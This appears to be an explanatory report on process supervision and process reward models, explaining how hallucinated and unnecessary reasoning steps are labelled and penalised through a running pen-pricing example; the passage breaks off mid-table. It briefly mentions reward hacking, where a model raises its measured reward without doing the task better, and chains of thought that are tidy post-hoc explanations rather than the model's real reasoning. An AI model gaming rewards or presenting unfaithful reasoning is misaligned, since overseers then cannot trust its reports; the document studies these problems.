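# Penalising hallucinated and unnecessary reasoning steps through process supervision

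## What is process supervision, and which steps count as hallucinated or unnecessary?

Process supervision trains a language model on judgements of its individual reasoning steps, whereas outcome supervision uses only judgements of its final answer. The steps are parts of the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Researchers have used process supervision to target hallucinated steps, which assert something false or unsupported, and unnecessary steps, which add nothing to the solution, in particular.

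A step is any unit of the reasoning chain that receives its own label or reward, usually a sentence, line or paragraph. The choice of unit is partly arbitrary. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that splitting a chain at sentences or blank lines can produce steps of uneven size, because the way a model lays out its text depends heavily on the format of its tuning data.

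A small arithmetic problem will serve as the running example. Pens cost 3 for £2; what do 12 pens cost? Suppose a model writes:

1. Twelve pens make four groups of three.
2. So the pens divide into four groups.
3. The shop adds a 10% surcharge to bulk orders.
4. Four groups at £2 each cost £8.

The final answer, £8, is correct, but two of the steps are faulty. Step 3 is hallucinated, since the question mentions no surcharge and step 4 never applies one. Step 2 is unnecessary because it only repeats step 1. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it rewards the whole chain, including the surcharge step. Process supervision judges each step separately.

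### Where the idea comes from

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran what they call the first comprehensive comparison of the two methods on a natural-language task. They used grade-school word problems much like the one about pens. Besides wrong answers, they counted trace errors, where the model reached the right answer through at least one wrong step. They did so because a teacher can easily throw out solutions with wrong answers, but a flawed solution with the right answer is much harder to catch. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, but a low rate of trace errors required either step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

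The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback, in the form of roughly 800,000 step labels (the PRM800K dataset). This time process supervision did better even on final answers. The work explicitly links process supervision to hallucination, though a little loosely. Lightman and colleagues introduce hallucinations as facts that a model invents when it is uncertain, while OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), uses the word for "logical mistakes" in general. The term therefore covers both an invented surcharge and a slip in multiplication, which are rather different faults.

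The announcement also credits the result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but OpenAI trained only the reward model on step labels. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately left its reinforcement learning to future work. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, treats the success of DeepSeek-R1, which it describes as trained on outcome rewards alone, as a challenge to OpenAI's finding. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI compared reward models by how well they pick out correct solutions, while R1's success concerns a model's accuracy after reinforcement learning. That accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's steps are true.

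### Process reward models and their two uses

People cannot grade every step of every chain that a model writes in training. The usual substitute is a process reward model (PRM), a second model that reads the question and the chain so far and scores each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the score as a probability, with $x$ for the question and $z_1, \ldots, z_t$ for the steps up to the current one:

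$$q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$$

A PRM is trained to imitate a grader, so it has the weaknesses of learned models. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts it with a program that checks the final answer. The program gives only one signal per chain, but that signal is hard to cheat as long as the checker is sound. A PRM gives a signal at every step, but that signal can be biased, badly calibrated or open to reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing the task any better.

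*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists two main uses for PRMs, test-time scaling and reinforcement learning. The common form of test-time scaling is best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete answers and the PRM picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If a PRM gives the four pen steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.95, the solution scores about 0.09. A chain with only the division and the final product scores 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. A chain that also keeps the restatement, but not the surcharge, scores about 0.90, so the unnecessary step lowers the score by only about 0.03. Best-of-N also leaves the model itself unchanged, so the model will keep inventing surcharges at the same rate, and only some of them will be kept from the user.

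Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model itself, which is called the policy. The policy generates rollouts, which are sampled completions that start from either the question or a partly written chain. Training then makes each piece of text more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline.

A common recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. With outcome supervision, response $i$ has reward $r_i$ and every token in it (a token is a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage:

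$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a process version, in which a PRM scores every step and the scores are standardised across all the steps in the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its step to the end of the response. The table shows both versions' calculations for four responses to the pen question, using a PRM that scores true steps 1 and false steps 0.

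| Response | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage of whole response | Step scores | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the four steps above | £8 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +2, +1, 0, +1 |
| B: steps 1 and 4 only | £8 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2, +1 |
| C: "Each pen costs £2. Twelve cost £24." | £24 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| D: "Twelve pens make six groups. They cost £12." | £12 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |

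Outcome rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so responses A and B both get +1, and training makes everything in A more likely, including the surcharge. Step scores have the same mean and standard deviation, so a true step gets +1 and a false one gets −1. The restatement gets +1. The surcharge gets −1 plus the +1 of the correct step after it, for a total of zero, so training does not make it less likely even though the PRM marked it as false. Turning scores into advantages is a separate decision, called credit assignment, and it can cancel a penalty.

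GRPO also learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for questions that are too easy or too hard. Under outcome supervision, the policy would learn nothing from four responses that all end at £8, even if three of them contained surcharges.

### True or false, useful or useless

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a PRM as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct". A step can have either property without the other.

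| | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | "So the pens divide into four groups." |
| **False** | "Each pen costs exactly 67p." (Twelve then come to £8.04, which the model rounds to £8.) | "The shop adds a 10% surcharge to bulk orders." |

False but useful steps are fairly common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark called ProcessBench, in which invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level questions. Often the model has guessed the answer by a shortcut, and the written argument does not support it.

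"Useful" has two meanings in their survey. In the first, a step is useful if it makes progress along a correct solution. In the second, a step's usefulness is proportional to the chance of reaching the right answer from there, which can be estimated by sampling rollouts from that point and counting successes. The 67p step does well by the second meaning but badly by the first. To cover both, this report calls a step unnecessary if removing it would neither make the answer less likely to be right nor leave a gap in the argument.

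By that definition the surcharge is unnecessary as well as hallucinated. When a step is both, graders generally label it as false. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), which introduced the evaluator ReasonEval, reserves the word "redundant" for steps that are valid but lack utility. ReasonEval classifies each step as positive, neutral or negative. A step's validity is the probability that it is positive or neutral, and its redundancy is the probability that it is neutral. A chain's validity is the lowest validity among its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy among them. In the pen chain, the surcharge would therefore determine the validity score and the restatement would determine the redundancy score.

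Most PRMs give each step a single score, which measures correctness. According to *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), standard PRMs penalise factual and logical errors but often give good scores to steps that are valid but unnecessary. The restatement that receives +1 in the GRPO example is one such step.

### Kinds of hallucinated step

"Hallucinated" can refer to at least three faults. The first is an invented fact, such as the surcharge. In *PRMBench*, a test set for PRMs, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) call a step counterfactual when it contradicts the established ground truth. They include, as a special case, the use of a rule that holds in some other domain but fails in this one.

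A claim can also lack support in the text that the model was supposed to work from, which Lee and Hockenmaier call a failure of groundedness. In one of their examples, a model states that the drummer Buddy Rich was born in Chicago when the retrieved document gives New York. That claim is also false, but an ungrounded claim can be true. Britain's standard rate of VAT is 20%, for example, but a step stating this in the pen problem would have no support in the question. Whether such a step counts as hallucinated depends on the task. If the instruction is to answer only from a supplied document, using outside knowledge is a fault. But ordinary arithmetic questions don't state that 4 × 2 = 8, so a grader who required textual support for every step would reject correct calculations.

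A step can also draw a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. "There are four groups at £2 each, so the pens cost £12" has grounded premises but a wrong inference. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this as a failure of validity. They also describe a subtler, related error, incoherence, in which a step relies on something the chain has not yet established. For example, a model might add 42 to a total without having shown where the 42 comes from. Even if the number turns out to be correct, the reader cannot tell why it is there.

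Most of the definitions of hallucination that Lee and Hockenmaier surveyed include both nonsense and departures from the source, though some works limit the term to unsupported claims. This report uses the broad sense, in which a hallucinated step asserts something false, invented, or unsupported by the given text or the earlier steps. A reward for "fewer hallucinations" may therefore cover only some of these errors, depending on which ones its grader can detect. For example, comparing a chain with a source document will catch the surcharge but may miss the £12.

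### Kinds of unnecessary step

The mildest case is restating the question ("Pens are 3 for £2"). A repetitive step restates something an earlier step established, as step 2 does. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) separates restated task information from steps that re-describe the model's existing plan, and adds a third pattern, self-debate, in which a model keeps revisiting the same alternatives. *CoTJudger* (2026) gives a workable test for repetition in its instructions to a grading model, which say that a step is probably not redundant if it produces a new intermediate result.

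Circular arguments are harder to classify. "The pens cost £8 because four groups cost £8, and four groups cost £8 because that is the price of the pens" wastes words and proves nothing. Song and colleagues class circular logic as a form of redundancy, under simplicity rather than soundness. That seems right when a model returns to a result it has properly derived. When the circular argument is the only support for the conclusion, the error is closer to drawing a conclusion that does not follow.

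The last kind is continuing to reason after the answer is found. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) examines chains that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for competition mathematics, using a judge model to find the earliest point from which the answer is recoverable. The judge placed that point at step 1 of 86 for an easy logarithm problem, which makes the chain 98.84% redundant, and at step 1 of 141 for a problem about seating people in a circle. A base-conversion problem took 45 steps with no redundancy, because every step contributed a new substitution.

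These percentages probably overstate the waste. In the seating problem, the first step only sets up the method (inclusion–exclusion, a standard counting technique), and the judge could evidently do the remaining calculation. Without the other 140 steps, this judge could still answer, but the written argument would be missing the calculation.

Human annotators also find it difficult to judge whether a step is necessary. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one team of annotators marked as necessary and another as unnecessary. A careful expert can usually settle whether 4 × 2 is 8, but how much a proof may leave out depends on who is reading it. *Valid ≠ Necessary* therefore warns that necessity can be harder to define consistently than correctness.

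### Why checking and backtracking are hard to classify

Suppose the model, having reached £8, adds, "Check: £8 divided by four groups is £2, which matches." Deleting the line changes nothing, so by the deletion test it is unnecessary. But the same is true of every check that finds no error. Checks are useful when they find a mistake, and the model cannot know beforehand which ones will. If training penalises every check that finds nothing wrong, the policy learns to stop checking. Some checks are pointless, though. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set for medical reasoning, gives the example of ordering a confirmatory test when the diagnosis is already well established.

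Backtracking, where a model notices an error and changes course, makes both labels harder to apply. For example, a chain might read: "With the surcharge the pens cost £8.80. Wait, the question mentions no surcharge. They cost £8." The first sentence is hallucinated. The second is true, and it is necessary if the first stays, because without it the chain gives two conflicting prices. But the first two sentences could be removed together without losing anything. They therefore have to be judged as a pair, and a PRM that scores one step at a time has no natural way to do that.

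The usual rule for correctness, that one wrong step makes the whole chain wrong, also fails when a later step can repair an earlier mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) is founded on this rule but acknowledges that it holds only for chains without backtracking. For other chains it proposes, so far only conceptually, removing whatever the model has retracted and judging the derivation that remains. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) still labels every step. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as incorrect, while a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. Under these rules, the "Wait" sentence counts as correct and the £8.80 does not.

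Counting successful rollouts can also make a false step look good. If a model tends to correct its own false surcharges, most rollouts that start from the surcharge will still reach £8. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for rollouts that succeeded only by revising the step being scored, and relabels them as failures for that step.

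Even recognising backtracking takes judgement. Under the counting guide in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), an explicit admission of error or a change of strategy midway counts as backtracking, but a comparison of two valid routes or a "however" that admits no mistake does not. Searching for the word "wait" would misclassify many of these cases.

### The two meanings of "faithful"

Papers on this subject use "faithful" in two largely unrelated senses. Lee and Hockenmaier find that it most commonly describes a step that is consistent with the question and the earlier steps. It can also describe a chain of steps that accurately represents the process inside the model that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the second sense and proposes testing for it by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. If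 the model divides the pens into five groups as instructed but still answers £8, it was probably not relying on the division.

A chain can be accurate without being faithful in this second sense, and the reverse. If a model really did reason from "each pen costs £2" to £24, its chain is faithful but wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise allows a chain with a wrong intermediate conclusion to count as faithful. If a model recalled £8 from its training data and then composed a tidy derivation, its chain is correct but unfaithful, and comparing the text with a reference solution will not expose this. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) states formally that a definition based on agreement with the true chain cannot distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards, so it adds a stricter definition based on intervening in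 the chain.

From here on, "grounded" means supported by the supplied source text, even where a paper writes "faithful to the context". "Faithful" describes only a chain that reflects the computation behind the answer. An ordinary PRM scores the text of the chain and has no access to that computation, so even a PRM that caught every surcharge and every restatement could rate the pen chain true and concise without establishing that the model had used it.

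## How are reasoning steps labelled?

A PRM learns what counts as a bad step from the labels in its training data. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), those labels commonly come from human annotators, rollouts or automated judges. Some developers instead plant errors in correct solutions, so they know in advance which steps are bad, and others check steps with a tool or against a source text. These methods would label the steps in the pen problem differently. Most can catch the invented surcharge, although rollouts will usually miss it, and hardly any have a label for the restatement.

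### Human ratings

To build the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues asked people to rate each step of model-written solutions as positive, neutral or negative. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The paper describes the neutral rating in two slightly different ways. In the main text, neutral steps are ambiguous and may be subtly misleading, or poor suggestions that are still technically valid. Under the more exact labelling instructions in the appendix, a step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

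Under the appendix's rules, the surcharge is negative and the restatement is neutral. A true step is also negative if it contains too much working to verify easily.

The neutral rating is close to a label for unnecessary steps, and the early data collection shows why such a label might be useful. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people rated several candidates for each next step. The solution then continued from a random positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". This happened because the model generated many true statements that led nowhere, even though no reward encouraged them at this point, and sometimes there was no better candidate to continue from.

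In the second phase, people rated the steps of complete solutions that the model had already written, and stopped at the first negative step. On the pen chain, they would rate step 1 positive, step 2 neutral and step 3 negative, and leave step 4 unrated. Stopping early limited the labelling work and made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler, since both methods then give the same information about a fully correct solution. But the data contain no ratings of steps after a solution's first error, whether those steps pad the solution out or correct the mistake.

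The PRM learned to predict all three ratings, so OpenAI could wait until it scored solutions to decide whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative. The choice made little difference to best-of-N accuracy. When Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with neutral steps counted as positive, and for 77.4% with them counted as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. They chose to count neutral steps as positive, so the restatement was treated as positive, like the division. This test was unlikely to favour a stricter policy on unnecessary steps, because it checked only whether the chosen answer was right.

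Because human labelling is expensive, Lightman and colleagues also tried to choose the most informative solutions for people to rate, a method called active learning. They looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current PRM scored highly but which ended in the wrong answer, so the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They did this over ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, they estimated that choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as much data as active learning.

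The selection also affects which hallucinated steps get labelled. It would normally pass over the pen chain, because the chain's final answer, £8, is correct. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, so PRM800K contains many false steps that led to wrong answers but probably few that left the answer unharmed. A PRM can still learn to recognise harmless false steps from the harmful ones, but it has fewer direct examples of them.

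OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels and kept 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions, after removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete. Before starting, each labeller had to rate 30 test problems and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, so labellers who passed could still make a fair number of errors. They also faced further hidden tests during the work. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but no model solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

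### Rollouts

Rollouts avoid the need for a human reader. To label a step, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut the chain off after it, have a model called the completer finish the solution $N$ times, and compare the resulting answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The hard estimate is 1 if any completion succeeds, and the soft estimate is the share that succeed:

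$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } j \text{ with } a_j = a^*}{N}$$

The table applies both to the pen problem, with eight completions for each step. The counts are invented.

| Chain cut off after | Completions that reach £8 | Hard estimate | Soft estimate |
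|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Step 2: "So the pens divide into four groups." | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Step 3: "The shop adds a 10% surcharge to bulk orders." | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A different opening: "Twelve pens make six groups of three." | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

After the surcharge, two completions apply it and answer £8.80, while six ignore it and answer £8. The hard estimate therefore gives the surcharge the same label as the correct division. The soft estimate lowers its score only to 0.75, because a fabricated step scores higher the less it affects the rest of the solution. A sound step on a harder question might also get 0.75.

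The restatement in step 2 gets the highest score under both estimates because the model is exactly as likely to succeed after it as after step 1. This unchanged success rate in the rollouts suggests that the step is unnecessary, but a label that records each step's success rate by itself leaves out the comparison. Some later methods make that comparison during training.

Even a serious error can pass the hard estimate. If each completion has probability $p$ of recovering from a false step, the chance that at least one of $N$ recovers is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.1$, that is 34% for four completions, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. More computation thus makes the hard estimate more lenient. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard estimate agreed with 86%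 of their labels at $N = 4$, and then agreement fell as $N$ rose, which they put down to false positives. The soft estimate kept moving closer to the human labels. (Their limitations section says that annotation quality rises with $N$, but their own results support this only for the soft estimate.)

The 86% may also overstate the labels' accuracy. The hand-labelled steps came from GSM8K's training set, and when Wang and colleagues removed those questions from a completer's training data, its labels became markedly worse. They conclude that a completer should ideally have learned the questions beforehand. That is easy to arrange for a fixed training set, but the 86% doesn't show how good the labels would be on new questions.

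Rollouts can also label a correct step as wrong. The appendix of Lightman and colleagues includes a trigonometry problem that their model solved in only 0.1% of attempts. A completer with that success rate would fail all eight attempts more than 99% of the time, so a correct first step would almost certainly get the label 0. A step that restated the question would also get a 0, but because the problem is hard, not because the step is unnecessary.

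Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions, and Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. They concede that this needs a lot of computing power but say it costs much less than human annotation. It also requires a known answer to every question. Reinforcement learning with their PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward model trained on final answers, accuracy reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. These figures measure only whether final answers are correct, which is what rollout labels predict, and not whether the steps are true.

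### How rollout labels compare with human ones

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team first labelled steps using rollouts and were disappointed with the results. They then trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources and compared them on two tests. The first was ProcessBench, in which a PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero. The second was best-of-8, averaged over seven sets of questions.

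| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, data from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model judge, same solutions as the row above | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. On best-of-8, Qwen's rollout labels scored highest, but none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The cleanest comparison in the table is between Qwen's rollouts and the model judge, because they labelled the same solutions. PRM800K differs in its questions, the model that wrote the solutions, and who labelled them.

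The reversal between the tests is plausibly because Best-of-8 checks only the final answer. Approving a chain with a wrong step that doesn't affect the answer won't lower a PRM's score, but rejecting it might. Zhang and colleagues checked this on ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but contained wrong steps. A PRM trained on the data from Wang and colleagues caught 3.8% of these errors on average, and one trained on PRM800K caught 38.2%. These averages are a bit rough, since one of the four question sets supplied only seven cases but counts for a quarter of the total, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

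The rollout-trained PRM also rejected many correct solutions. On olympiad problems, the version trained on Qwen's own data accepted only 41.3% of the fully sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained PRM. It also caught fewer of the flawed ones (12.7% against 24.7%). This is what one would expect if rollout labels often mark correct steps as wrong on hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying problem as confusing a PRM with a value model. A PRM should assess whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer. The distinction affects how to combine the step scores. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that its own step is correct. But rollout scores are overlapping predictions of whether the same final answer will be correct, and the researchers found that using only the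 last one worked better. In several published PRMs, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step more than 40% of the time, which indicates that those PRMs were mostly grading the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried a range of pass marks for rollout labels, and both error detection and best-of-8 accuracy got worse as the pass mark rose. The most lenient rule, which fails a step only if all eight completions fail, worked best. Requiring at least seven successes out of eight would fail the surcharge in the invented example, but presumably such a strict pass mark also fails too many true steps on hard questions.

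Combining rollouts with a judge worked better. The Qwen team kept a solution only if both methods agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained, and a PRM trained on these matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels trained clearly better PRMs than soft labels, although the two had performed equally well before. The team used a larger version of this recipe to train its released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and detected 53.9% of the errors in solutions with correct answers.

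The filter would still discard the pen chain, because the judge would place the first error at step 3 while the rollouts would show no error. The same happens to any fabrication that the completer can ignore, so the training data will contain few such steps labelled as wrong. The released PRM must have learned to catch these errors mainly from other examples, and it still missed almost half of them.

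### Model judges

A judge is a language model that reads the solution and labels each step. Unlike rollouts, it assesses the content of each step, so it can reject the surcharge even though the answer is right. Lightman and colleagues used a version of this in their smaller experiments, where their large PRM labelled data for smaller PRMs. They counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, because they had noticed that the model was slightly biased towards positive labels.

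In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge model could label steps without known answers or human labels. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems. A second model, with 32 billion parameters, checked every solution 16 separate times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. This required about a million written checks, so this method also takes a lot of computation.

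To test the labels, Rahman and colleagues marked 75 solutions (788 steps) themselves without looking at the judge's verdicts. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched on 76%. The sample is small, and the people marking it had designed the method. Raw agreement also depends on how common errors are. About 73% of steps in PRM800K are correct, so a judge that marked every step correct would match about 73% of that dataset's labels. The improvement from 76% to 89% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

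The gain from voting is also smaller than it would be if the judge's mistakes were random. If each check were right 76% of the time on every step, and the 16 checks erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual figure is 89%, which suggests that the judge repeats the same mistake on some steps (or that the human markers were wrong on them). Voting removes occasional errors, but a judge that treats bulk surcharges as normal will approve this one in most of its 16 readings.

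PRMs trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 63.9 for labels from single checks. Voting still raised the score, from 61.8 to 65.1, when Rahman and colleagues used a judge of the same size as the model that wrote the solutions, rather than a larger one. They also had the judge criticise and revise its own first check. Combined with a vote on the overall verdict, this reached 66.9, slightly below voting on each step.

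Surprisingly, showing the judge the correct answer helped less than voting. PRMs trained on those labels scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer anchors the judge, which tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. In the pen chain, a judge shown that the answer is £8 would be more likely to approve the surcharge, so the labelling would in effect revert to outcome supervision.

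Their judge could label a step only "correct" or "incorrect", so the restatement counts as correct. This comes from the choice of prompt more than from a limit of the method. A developer could label unnecessary steps separately by asking a judge whether each step produces a new intermediate result, as the CoTJudger instructions do. Those labels would then be subject to the same disagreements about necessity that human annotators have.

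### Planted errors

A developer can insert an error into a correct solution instead of looking for errors in existing ones, so the label is known from the start. In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) did this for six types of hallucination and trained a separate small PRM to detect each type.

Li and colleagues used Llama3-70B, an open model, to plant the errors in two stages. First the model checked whether a given step was suitable for a given type of error. A calculation error, for example, needs a step with a calculation in it, and a contradiction of the question needs a step that refers to the question. Then the model wrote a false next step, following instructions for that type and two worked examples. For a fabrication, the model was instructed to write something plausible that nobody could verify and that contradicted no well-known fact. One worked example continues a correct account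 of DNA by citing an institute in Zurich that has supposedly found a fifth base called "neomine". Li and colleagues expanded 700 training problems from each of GSM8K and MATH into 12,000 examples per set, with the six error types in balance.

The table gives an invented example of each type for the pen problem. The scores come from a test in which three graduate students labelled solutions written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The students agreed with one another 79% of the time. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that had the fault) and recall (the share of faulty steps that the detector flagged).

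| Type of hallucination | Example | FG-PRM, F1 | ChatGPT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the question | "Pens cost 4 for £2." | 0.526 | 0.442 |
| Contradicts an earlier step | "Since there are five groups, ..." | 0.575 | 0.552 |
| Ignores the instruction | Gives the price of one pen instead of 12 | 0.513 | 0.510 |
| Wrong calculation or inference | "Four groups at £2 each cost £12." | 0.377 | 0.377 |
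| Contradicts a known fact | "There are 90 pence in a pound." | 0.426 | 0.487 |
| Fabrication | "The shop adds a 10% surcharge to bulk orders." | 0.484 | 0.840 |

ChatGPT detected hallucinations better than FG-PRM on average, with a mean score of 0.531 against 0.484, although Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that FG-PRM outperforms both ChatGPT and Claude-3. ChatGPT also led on the synthetic test data, by 0.513 to 0.499. FG-PRM was better at detecting steps that contradicted the question or earlier steps, but far worse at detecting fabrications, the category that includes the surcharge. Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to their detectors' small size and limited knowledge of the world. That seems reasonable for invented institutes, but checking whether a question mentions a surcharge takes no outside knowledge.

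Planted labels give the exact location of an error, but a model made that error because it was instructed to. Planted errors may be more blatant than those a model makes when solving problems normally, or may differ in style. A PRM could then learn to detect signs that an error was planted. *FG-PRM*'s best evidence against this comes from using its PRM to choose among 64 real solutions. It reached 94% on GSM8K and 57% or 58% on MATH, depending on the base model, while a PRM trained on rollout labels reached 91% and 53% or 54%. Each test set held 100 problems, so a three-point lead is about three problems.

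Li and colleagues deliberately left redundancy out of their six types, on the grounds that it is generally easier to spot than the errors they cover. The restatement therefore passes all six detectors. The way they add up the scores makes this worse. Each detector $R_t$ gives each of the $L$ steps $y_i$ in a solution +1 for "no error" and −1 for an error, and the solution's reward is the total:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_t(x, y_i)$$

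Suppose that only the fabrication detector flags the surcharge. The four-step pen chain then receives 24 judgements, 23 of them favourable, and scores 22. The clean chain, with just the division and the final product, receives 12 favourable judgements and scores 12. The restatement alone adds 6 points to the longer chain's score. Even if all six detectors flagged the surcharge, the two chains would only tie. Averaging over steps would avoid this problem, so the fault lies in how the formula combines the labels, not in planting errors as such.

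A stricter way to plant errors is to build the whole chain from formal parts. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) writes each step as a set of supporting facts, the rule applied to them and the resulting conclusion. Correct and erroneous chains share the same format, and the PRM isn't given the fields that record the type of error, so it can't infer the label from the layout. A step is labelled good if it is valid given the steps before it. Under this scheme, the surcharge fails because no facts support it, but the restatement passes because it follows trivially from step 1.

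### Tools and source texts

Developers can also leave part of the judgement to a tool outside the reasoning model. To check claims about a supplied text, they usually use an entailment model, which predicts whether one passage supports another. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) splits a chain into sentences and checks each one with the entailment model HHEM-2.1. A sentence scores +1 if the source supports it and −1 if not. The paper uses question-answering datasets such as SQuAD and HotpotQA, where the text should contain most of what a model needs to say.

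In the pen problem, this check should give the surcharge −1 because nothing in the question supports it. The correct calculation in step 4 may also get −1 unless the entailment model can do the arithmetic. Copying the question is the safest step a model could write, since it always gets +1. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* notes that correct steps with no new information earn high rewards under this scheme, and adds a separate penalty for them.

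In mathematics, the comparison text can be a reference solution instead of the question. Wang and colleagues tested an older labelling method that approves a step if an entailment model matches it to any step in a reference solution. It agreed with their hand labels on 61.3% of steps with a small entailment model and 75.6% with a 13-billion-parameter one, while rollouts from a 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85.0%. Matching numbers with the reference steps did about as well as the larger entailment model, at 75.0%. Both methods can mislabel a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. For example, if the reference solution groups pens in threes, the steps of a solution that finds the price of one pen and multiplies by 12 will not match it.

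Tools are suited to labelling steps that a computer can carry out. *SCI-PRM* (2026), a PRM for scientific reasoning, runs the code in a step inside a sealed environment and records the output or the error message. The step is automatically labelled negative if the code has a syntax error, crashes or times out. If the code works, its output is added to the chain. Rollouts then continue from the step, while a model judge checks whether the tool was a sensible choice, its inputs were right and its output was used properly.

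The second stage is needed because a program can run correctly and still answer the wrong question. Running a line of code that multiplies £8 by 1.1 confirms that the result is £8.80, but only a judge who compares the step with the question will see that the shop never announced a surcharge. Execution is even less useful for detecting the restatement, which contains nothing to run. Even if a program repeated the division of 12 by 3, it would give the right result both times.

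### What each method can see

The table shows the label each method would probably give the two bad steps. The rollout figures use the invented counts from earlier.

| Method | What the label depends on | Surcharge | Restatement | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
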